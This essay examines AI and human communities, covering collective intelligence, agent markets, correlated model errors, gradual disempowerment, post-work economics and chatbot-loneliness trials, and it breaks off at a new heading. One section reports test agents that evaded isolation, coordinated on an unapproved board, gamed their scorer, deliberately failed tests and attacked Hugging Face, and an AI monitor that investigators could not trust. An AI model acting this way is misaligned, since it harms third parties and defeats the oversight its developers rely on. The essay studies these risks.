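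On Doom Debates, Shapira compared this to wearing a hard hat on an island during a nuclear war. Tang replied that defenders would improve as the attackers did, and cited Taiwan's AI scanner for scam advertisements. When the scanner detects a familiar kind of scam, it emails the celebrity pictured to ask whether the advertisement is genuine. If it isn't, the scanner arranges for the platform to remove it.

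This answers part of the objection by showing that a defence can be fast. But the removal works because the platforms obey Taiwanese law. The system could not stop an opponent that ignored the law and attacked the computers it runs on.

Tang expects an "inevitable window of offense dominance", a period when attacking is easier than defending in cybersecurity, persuasion and perhaps biology. Tang advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and preparing to recover from them, as Taiwan does with earthquakes. This is sensible for damage that people can repair, but it offers little protection if an attacker can use the window to gain permanent control, or if a disaster leaves nobody to rebuild.

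In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin also looked beyond defence and discussed a "soft pause", in which governments would cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if the danger became acute. This would give defenders time, but small systems would then depend on an authority or coalition able to enforce the pause on the strongest companies and countries.

### Babel and the walls of Jerusalem

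In the July interview, Tang explained the choice between one AI and many with a contrast from *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) by Pope Leo XIV. In Tang's paraphrase, a single superintelligence is like the Tower of Babel, which is very high but brittle, and concentrates power. The alternative is like rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem, where each household and group repairs its own section in its own way. Tang compared these sections to the eight million kami.

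The biblical story also includes much of what the kami still lack. In the Book of Nehemiah, the king of Persia permits the work and supplies timber, and Nehemiah, his governor, organises the builders. When neighbouring peoples threaten to attack, half of Nehemiah's men stand guard while the other half build. A gap in one family's section of the wall could have let an enemy into the city, so every household had a reason to help the slowest builders.

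## Intelligence as a property of groups, and the AI agents of July 2026

Some researchers think that intelligence has always been a property of groups, and that AI will not change this. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of one enormous self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next intelligence explosion to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning people.

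This combines two claims, that advanced intelligence will be collective and that people will belong to the collective. The first could be true without the second, because a collective of many AI systems could have no human members.

### Scribes and agents

Evans and his co-authors support their forecast in three ways:

- Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime.
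- Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, produce something like a debate between several voices.
- AI agents now work in groups. An agent with a difficult task can start copies of itself, give each copy part of the task and combine the results.

The history is a good reason to expect that powerful AI will be social in some sense, but a weaker reason to expect that people will have a say. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but they gained nothing from the leap that language made possible. Even members of the new unit may not steer it. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy, and conclude that the system was more intelligent than he was. The system still needed him, though, because only people could write.

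Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. One trillion agents would be 125 for every person, so people would have less than 1% of the influence if it were proportional to numbers. Evans and colleagues want institutions to prevent this. They would design well-defined roles for people and agents, similar to "judge" and "jury", which allow a court to work whoever fills them. They would also have AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. They write that "humans remain in the loop", but this describes the institutions they hope for, and their three arguments don't guarantee it.

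### The debate inside one model

The evidence about reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on that study, so it is not independent support.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models. Another AI then counted instances of four conversational behaviours in the models' working: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

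The reasoning models did much more of this, even after the researchers accounted for their longer working. The share of problems on which DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with the same origins. R1 also behaved this way more often on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, the AI reader identified five distinct voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. The researchers also tested the reader on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, and it matched 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

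To test whether the conversation helped, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. A typical puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Surprise pattern | Puzzles solved |
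|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Left alone | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the pattern doubled the score, but weakening it lowered the score by only about three points, so the model's normal performance apparently did not depend much on this kind of surprise. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns raised the score only about four points more than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation. Much of the gain may therefore come from one signal that makes the model stop and look again, and less from conversation in general.

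The researchers also trained a very small model on the puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers and a tidy format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and its reasoning included more self-questioning, which had not been rewarded. They then showed some models worked solutions written as conversations, and others the same problems solved in a single voice, before training them on the puzzles. After 40 steps of training, the models shown conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for those shown a single voice. With a different small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. A model that had seen neither kind of example learned more slowly than those shown conversations but eventually caught up.

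Kim and colleagues therefore have fairly good evidence that something like internal debate helps small models learn to solve puzzles. Evans and colleagues go further, writing that such debate "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models. But the causal experiments used small models, mostly on arithmetic, and the evidence about DeepSeek-R1 itself is correlational.

The voices are also much less independent than members of a community. They share one set of learned numbers and one reward, and they produce one answer. None of them can leave, or speak for a neighbourhood. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the working is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion. In either case, a model that can supply its own sceptic has less need for outside sceptics. The finding fits Yudkowsky's expectation of one large mind that outperforms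 a thousand scientists at least as well as it fits the idea of a network of communities.

### Corporations, democracies and forests

The economist Glen Weyl says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a November 2025 talk in which he counted "corporations, democracies, religions, cultures" as superintelligences because they can do things that no person can do alone. His examples included *kaizen*, a Japanese method of improving factories. No worker could learn everything about making a car, but managers told workers on the production line enough about the whole process that they could improve their own step.

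Weyl argues that digital systems become less useful when engineers separate them from people, and also dangerous, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. Tang (2026), who shares Weyl's view of superintelligence, applied a similar argument to chatbots in a talk at MIT. A chatbot that talks to one person is under pressure to flatter, since a customer who dislikes its answers can cancel. If a family puts the same model into its group chat, it has to help the members get on with one another. This is plausible for a family whose members disagree, but a group that shares one opinion may enjoy flattery as much as one person does.

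Bostrom's original definition of superintelligence excluded corporations. Weyl can define the word to include them, but the forecast stays the same, because a self-improving AI would be another superintelligence and might still overpower the rest. Corporations are also mixed evidence for the value of collective intelligence, since feedback protects a community only if the company has to act on it. Meta consists of people and receives a great deal of feedback, yet when Taiwan blocked scam advertisements, Meta's systems showed more of them elsewhere.

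*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the habit of imagining a lone machine to how researchers define and test artificial general intelligence. Most definitions treat intelligence as something an individual has, and most tests give one model a task to do by itself. The paper names Bostrom as an exception. He compares machines with the combined ability of all humanity, and treats firms, academic communities and countries as ways of increasing intelligence. His 2014 book describes a "collective superintelligence" made up of many lesser minds. So he can accept that intelligence is collective and still expect a singleton.

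Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer a better reason to include people. Following the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, they describe democracy as a form of social intelligence, in which different people pool what they know, try a solution, raise objections and revise it in light of the results. Anderson's example is a set of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Many of them allowed one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had work at home. Because the groups left out women, who were the main users of the forests, they managed the forests less fairly and also less efficiently.

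This shows how exclusion can make a group less intelligent. Excluding the villagers would matter less to a group of AI agents that could learn about the forest from satellites and sensors. The other half of Anderson's argument would still apply, because the villagers have a right to help decide what the forest is for. But that is a reason people ought to be included, not evidence that they will be.

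### A market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains how general intelligence might arise without anyone building a generally intelligent machine. Suppose a company wants a financial report that no single agent can produce. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and another to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary itself. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one model that can do everything, so businesses have a reason to connect more and more of them. At some point the network might be able to do any task a person can. The paper calls such a network a "patchwork AGI".

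The idea is close to Drexler's AI services, but Tomašev and his co-authors are more worried about the result. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so a network might become far more capable than any of its members without anyone noticing, even if every agent in it passed its tests.

They propose to let agents trade with one another inside a controlled market, with rules such as these:

| Rule | How it would work |
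|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through channels that people monitor |
| Identity | Each agent has a permanent identifier that leads to a legal owner |
| Deposits | An agent puts up money before a risky task, and loses it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence |
| Charges for harm | An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays more to add data |
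| Circuit breakers | Trading slows or stops if, for example, agents suddenly send far more messages |
| Limits on power | Regulators tax any group that gathers too much computing power |

Most of these rules have precedents in ordinary finance, and they depend just as heavily on enforcement. A deposit of $1,000 will deter an agent from cheating to gain $100 only if overseers catch more than one cheat in ten. Tomašev and colleagues add that careful agents may cost more to run, so customers may prefer careless ones. They also expect agents to work too fast for people to check every important decision.

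Someone would have to keep the register, hold the deposits and stop the trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, might take control of these central functions. An operator nobody could remove would be close to a singleton within the market, even if millions of independent agents traded there.

In one version of the scenario, people direct the agents and check their work. In another, the agents set the goals and hire people for narrow jobs that need expertise or physical work. Tomašev and colleagues still count the second version as a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. Humans belong to this collective but decide nothing in it, so membership alone does not keep a community relevant.

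### Hutter's society of agents

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist then at the Australian National University, had already described a society of AI agents with no real place for ordinary people. In his default scenario, the agents live in a simulated world on computers that become ever faster. They cooperate and compete, as people do. Those that want more computing power tend to get it, so over time they make up most of the society.

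People outside can follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back slowly. But if the society runs ten times as fast as human life, then after a year, people who watched day and night would have seen one year of its history and have nine years of recordings left to watch. Hutter thought their instruments would eventually fail to keep up too. He also argued from information theory that an efficient society would compress its messages, and that perfectly compressed messages look exactly like random noise to anyone without the key.

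The outsiders' fate depends on how the society grows. If it only makes better use of a fixed amount of matter, people can live beside it without understanding it. If it converts ever more matter into computers, people must compete with it for resources, and Hutter expected them to lose. People who connected their brains to computers would not escape this for long, because the artificial part would keep growing until the biological part became superfluous.

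Hutter called his predictions speculative, and people can still have some control over a system they cannot follow. Nobody understands the whole world economy, but voters can change a tax because the economy runs at a human pace and because people who obey the law staff the courts and tax offices. A society of fast agents would have neither feature unless someone built it in, which is what Evans and colleagues want to do. Hutter gives a reason to do this before the agents become too fast to follow.

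### Many agents with the same opinion

A large group of agents may also have very few points of view. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of one model, and count this as an advantage because copies are less likely to have different goals. But copies are also less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

Even models from different companies are more alike than you would expect from their number. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg studied more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even across companies.

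*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found the same tendency in replies to questions that have no correct answer. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most replies were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

The effect on a group's judgement can be dramatic. Suppose 1,200 agents each estimate how many people will use a new bus route, and someone takes the average. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as this number of independent estimates:

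1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

The 60% figure is not a correlation of this kind, so it cannot go directly into the formula. But the table shows that even slight similarity between members removes most of the benefit of having a large group. A town meeting of fifty people with different jobs and histories might well contain more independent judgement than a thousand agents.

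Similarity also weakens safety measures. Tomašev and colleagues want several layers of defence, and say that these will work well if the causes of their failures are largely unrelated. Suppose that each of four safeguards misses one attack in ten. One attack in 10,000 gets past all four if their failures are independent, but one in ten does if they use similar models and all miss the same attacks.

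### The agents of July 2026

In July 2026 a large society of AI agents formed without anyone intending it. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards relaxed, and had meant each to work alone. Instead they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, put the number of agents on the board at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July.

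According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, one agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the following days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 per agent. They shared what they had learned, asked one another for help and divided large problems into smaller ones. About 700 eventually joined the activity against Hugging Face.

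One of the agents became an important coordinator and issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. If 1,200 agents had issued assignments equally, each would have accounted for less than 0.1%. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Of the 30 agents whose records the investigators examined, nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. The sample is small, so the share among all agents might be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half.

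The agents also developed something like customs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent whose written reasoning included "We should obey collective". That agent stalled for a time, then apparently let the others persuade it to try an experiment that made it fail its own test. Agents described such failures as "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, wrote that the group had its own dialect and hierarchy, and called it a "complex mini-society of AIs". At least one agent, however, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

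This looks very much like the collective intelligence that Evans and colleagues describe, with specialists, a hierarchy and a division of labour, but it had no human members. People had set the test and would later investigate the results, and Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the attack, but none of them took part in the group's decisions. One incident in a test with relaxed safeguards cannot show how agents usually behave, but it does show that an intelligent collective need not include people, even when people built all its members and its messages were largely in human language.

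The group also lacked several things that make a human community more than an efficient team. Its members had very little to lose. A farmer in Törbel who put too many cows on the pasture had to live beside his neighbours the next winter, whereas an agent's run soon ended and OpenAI could start another. The agents' sacrifices, such as giving up a score on a test, are not comparable to a soldier giving up his life. Hutter had predicted that individual lives would lose value in a society where copying is easy. The sacrifices may be an early sign of this, though the agents may also have picked up the language of sacrifice from human writing.

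Dissent had little effect either. The agent that refused could stay out, but it apparently had no meeting, court or vote through which to make the others answer its objection, and the attack went ahead without it. The group had ways to assign work and share results, but seems to have had none for asking whether the work was right or who would suffer from it. Its aim was also much narrower than a community's, and no agent joined for company. Many agents believed their assigned tasks were impossible and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

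Evans and colleagues could fairly reply that these gaps support their case for designing institutions for agents. Some of the rules Tomašev and colleagues propose might have helped. A circuit breaker could have stopped the agents as soon as the number of messages jumped, if OpenAI was watching the board. The rule about insulation is less reassuring. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, and it had already shut down a system through which they had been leaving notes since May, but by 8 July they had found another way to communicate.

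Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression, not a measurement, and the agents were far from a decisive strategic advantage. But she doubted that people would get another warning before it was too late.

The investigation tested the proposal that AI systems should check other AI systems. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They found it unreliable at this kind of work. They did not catch it lying about what the other agents had done, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

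## What becomes of communities when human work is not needed

The agents of July 2026 needed nobody's help for a few days, but the companies that built and housed them still depended on people for most things. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people would keep any power if that changed and AI could do everything that people do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people in such a world live in safety and great comfort, and asks what they would have left to live for.

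### Why institutions have served people

People influence economies, states and cultures partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and arguing. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence through being needed, although hardly anyone notices it. Institutions cannot work without people, so even selfish ones have had to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate.

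In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. When workers spend their wages on coffee, they give farmers, shippers and baristas a reason to supply it. If AI did the work, their income would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would produce what those owners wanted.

States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted a strong economy and a loyal army had reason to build schools and extend rights. Soldiers and officials could also refuse orders. AI could staff government offices and guard rulers, and its owners could pay the taxes.

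Ideas also depend on people. The Shakers, an American religious community, forbade sex and relied on converts. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. A belief that leaves its followers unable to replace themselves usually fades, which limits the harm it can do. But if AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of a culture, a harmful ideology could flourish without human followers.

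Competition would weaken all these links. A firm that made a person approve every purchase would lose business to one that let AI decide in seconds, and a country that kept human generals might fear a neighbour that didn't. Expectations would speed up the shift to AI. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train for it, and firms will then have to rely on AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than ever and reach wider audiences, yet have little influence in the states around them. In the absolute case, people cannot get even necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

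### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread through the same connections that might be expected to let the three systems correct one another. Those connections include the state's power to restrain companies and the public's power to restrain the state through its opinions.

Suppose a port replaces its 2,000 dockers with machines. The dockers' union can no longer close the port, and the town loses the taxes on their wages. The port's owner now pays most of the town's taxes, so the council gives more weight to the owner's wishes. The owner also funds the local news service, where an AI writes favorable stories about automation. When the council considers a tax on machines, few residents support it, and the owner threatens to move. Every AI system has done what it was told, and nobody has seized power. No singleton has appeared either, since the port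 may have a dozen competitors.

Using one system to repair another can also create a new weakness. If the government supports the dockers with a monthly payment, they can buy food again, but they then rely on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

Other reasons for treating people well matter more than this argument implies. Democracies have extended rights and pensions to many people whose labour they did not need, including people too disabled to work. But the voters who approved those measures were mostly workers and taxpayers who had sick relatives and expected to grow old. Nobody knows how generous a state would be if it needed none of its citizens.

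### States that live on oil

The closest thing to a test is a "rentier state", which gets most of its money from a source such as oil rather than its people's work.

Suppose a government collects $100, all from taxes on its citizens' incomes. If it neglects the schools until incomes fall by a fifth, it loses $20. If $90 comes from oil and only $10 from these taxes, the same neglect costs it $2. It can also use the oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal.

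Kuwait's government gets about 90% of its revenue from oil. Its citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Most Kuwaitis remained comfortable, but they lost their main way of influencing the government.

Norway, however, was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. In a 2011 study, political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing income from oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. So the comparison with oil-rich countries is weaker evidence than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, and countries that start with strong institutions may keep them.

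AI might still be worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace the people a state depends on, while oil revenue can only be used to pay them. Norway needs its people to run its hospitals, courts and companies, and even Kuwait needs officials and soldiers.

### Good wages and a vanishing share

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) shows why wages need not fall to nothing even if AI could do every job. He supposes that computers can do each kind of work, including physical work through machines, using a finite amount of computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

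He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. The rest, which may include crafts and hospitality, is "supplementary" work. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and A is what one unit of compute can produce. A worker earns A times the compute they save.

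For example, suppose a town has 100 workers. Replacing each worker would require one unit of compute, which can produce goods worth $50,000 a year.

| Units of compute | Output | Each worker's wage | Workers' share of income | Fall in output if half the workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% | 0.5% |

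The wage does not fall, because each worker frees a unit of compute that can earn $50,000 elsewhere, and it does not rise, because an employer asked to pay $60,000 would use compute instead. The same limit applies to supplementary work, which firms would automate if its wages rose too far.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce as before. This applies to total wages, so individual workers may still lose heavily. The argument also assumes that only compute and labour are scarce. A zone without AI would need land, and might have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo replies that people own land too, so their combined income from wages and land would still rise. But a tenant who earns $50,000 could still be worse off if their rent rose by $30,000.

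The last column of the table matters most for communities. A strike by half the workers would be serious in the first row and barely noticeable in the third, though everyone's wage is the same. Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that they would be missed if they stopped, and that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed".

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income would go to the owners of compute. Tang has described the singularity as a future in which "only connections between a few individuals remain important". If a few people owned most of the compute, the economy in Restrepo's model would fit that description fairly well, even if no superintelligence ruled anyone.

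### Keeping votes and capital

One reply is that people do not need to work if they own assets and can vote. In the last row of the table, compute earns $495 million a year. If the 100 residents owned it equally, each would receive $4.95 million on top of their wages. If one resident owned it all, the other 99 would still have their wages of $50,000 each. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax these gains to pay everyone an income, or treat compute as a public resource and share the returns.

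Alaska has tried something similar with oil revenue, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore full dividends, but most later payments still fell short of the old formula. Residents could put pressure on the state by voting, but they had no secure claim to the money.

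Private shares are harder to take away than public payments, but their owners can lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who owns 0.001% of an AI company will receive dividends but will not decide what it builds.

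Votes could protect people better than shares, because voters can change who owns what. But votes work only while officials and soldiers obey election results, which is why AI-enabled coups would be so dangerous. This reply is therefore strongest early on, when voters who still have jobs can secure public ownership and constitutional protections that their unemployed grandchildren might be too weak to win.

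### Requiring a person's consent

Laws could also require that people make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposals, but expect it to be mostly a stopgap. The more such a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it may fall behind one that doesn't.

Companies can also obey the rule without respecting its purpose. An official who has to approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She will probably learn to click "approve" unless something looks very strange.

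The objection is weaker where consent is the whole point. Nobody would gain much by letting an AI agree to a marriage on someone's behalf. Many countries still use juries, although professional judges would be quicker, because people want fellow citizens to decide. A town could require a public vote before anyone builds on its common land, and it would lose little by waiting a month. So the law can probably protect human decisions fairly well in family life, local planning and criminal justice. It will have much more trouble in war and finance, where a delay of a few seconds can mean defeat.

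### How slowly AI might spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so completely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually and under human control. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates invention, such as a new language model, from innovation, which turns the invention into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt their lives to them. We can't infer much from a test of a model's ability about how long the later stages will take.

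Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with a large motor. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI. If they are right, firms will still need people, though for different work. This is their most important disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues, who expect firms that keep people in control to lose to firms that don't. At present, a badly supervised AI can cost a firm a great deal, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the advantage of keeping people in control will shrink if AI becomes more reliable than its supervisors.

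The slow spread of AI does not by itself answer the argument about gradual disempowerment, which is gradual by definition. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology whose effects arrive slowly at first may still come to differ from earlier ones. AI might learn to manage a factory, for example, which electricity never could. Some firms also adapt much faster than others, as Anthropic's reliance on Claude for coding suggests.

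A shortage of computing power could also cause a delay. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. At that rate, eight billion brains do 80,000 times as much as all the computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take about 16 years to catch up. But an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic with almost none. The delay would then depend on how quickly developers find the right methods, and Restrepo expects wages in some occupations to drop suddenly when they do.

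*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for generally assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But unemployed voters might block new data centres, and a government facing riots might have little money for chips. People could lose much of their influence and still have enough to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can still intervene, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for doing so.

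### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom leaves these dangers aside and imagines a "solved world", in which technology is about as advanced as it can be and people govern themselves well.

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". People could still spend their time exercising, learning, shopping and raising children. In the next step, "deep redundancy", most of the practical reasons for doing those things disappear too. A drug keeps people as fit as running would, a machine adds knowledge directly to the brain, and a robot looks after a child more patiently than its parents can.

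Bostrom offers several answers to the fear that such lives would be empty. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. They could also have purposes that come from other people and from tradition. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice cannot do it for him. A family that wants to honour its ancestors by keeping up a ceremony has to perform the ceremony itself.

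The last answer gives communities a larger role than they have in Bostrom's argument about takeover. When practical problems run out, other people's wishes may be among the few remaining reasons that a particular person has to do a task. But this works only if people still care about one another's wishes and would, for example, rather have a song from a brother than from a machine.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher reached a similar point in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work makes many people's lives worse, but he worries that automation will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. If an AI cures diseases and resolves conflicts, people can enjoy the results but cannot take credit for them. He therefore recommends a "virtual utopia" in which people devote themselves to games, broadly defined as pursuits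 with rules and standards that they choose, including crafts and sports.

Games restore some of the dependence on other people that automation removes. A football team needs a goalkeeper, and the rules can require a human even if a robot would play better. The goalkeeper's teammates then rely on her as much as players do now. But the stakes are lower than in many older kinds of community. If she stops coming, the team loses a match, whereas a farmer whose neighbours stop coming at harvest may lose the crop.

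### Friendship without dependence

A community can be valuable as a means to other things, such as food, safety or a job, or valuable in itself, so that people have reason to want it even if it brings nothing else. One can test for the second kind of value by imagining a machine that supplies all the other benefits and asking whether anything would be missing without the community.

Aristotle wrote that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. He distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from the best kind, in which people value each other's character, and he expected useful friendships to end when the benefit did. On this view, full automation would end many business friendships but leave the best kind intact.

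The two values can be harder to separate than this. The members of a volunteer lifeboat crew value one another's company and would not trade it for a faster rescue service, but their friendship consists partly of trusting one another in dangerous seas. If drones did all the rescues, the crew could still meet in the pub, but they would lose some of what they valued. In 1998 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its usefulness. One of his examples was the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The crew's friendship may be valuable in this way.

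Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, has argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a reason to do things for the other person. If friends never needed anything, they would have little to do for each other.

Some needs can be met only by a particular person. A robot can bring soup to someone who is ill, but it cannot apologise for what a friend said last week, forgive a brother, or remember a childhood that two people shared. Friends would still depend on each other for these things, however capable AI became. So friendship could survive even if people no longer needed each other's practical help, although they might have fewer reasons to meet in the first place.

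An AI could also threaten this kind of friendship by making people less interested in it. Whether that will happen is an empirical question, and several experiments offer some evidence.

### Experiments with chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments, run at MIT with OpenAI's help. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each pairing one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (free choice, personal or non-personal).

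By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might have caused both changes. The differences between groups were small. People who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked more. Fang and colleagues therefore could not show that chatbots displaced human company.

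*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people who used a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely after using it than a control group on four of the seven days. This is good evidence that chatbots can briefly relieve loneliness, but longer trials have found less benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily conversation with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games, and found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. After one week and again after two, the chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others than the word-game players did, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot had replaced their friends.

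*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants in all and found no significant effect on loneliness. However, the results varied so much that they are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot was no better than the journal. New students badly need friends, and a fellow student can become one, so the advantage of texting a person over a chatbot might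 be smaller among people who are already settled.

These trials lasted only weeks, and most participants had not chosen to use an AI companion. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, which was in turn linked to lower well-being. Both links were weak. Between users whose involvement differed by one standard deviation, the indirect difference in well-being through time with people was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and human company in the same follow-up survey, so the results could also reflect people turning to chatbots after losing friends.

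### Taking the AI away

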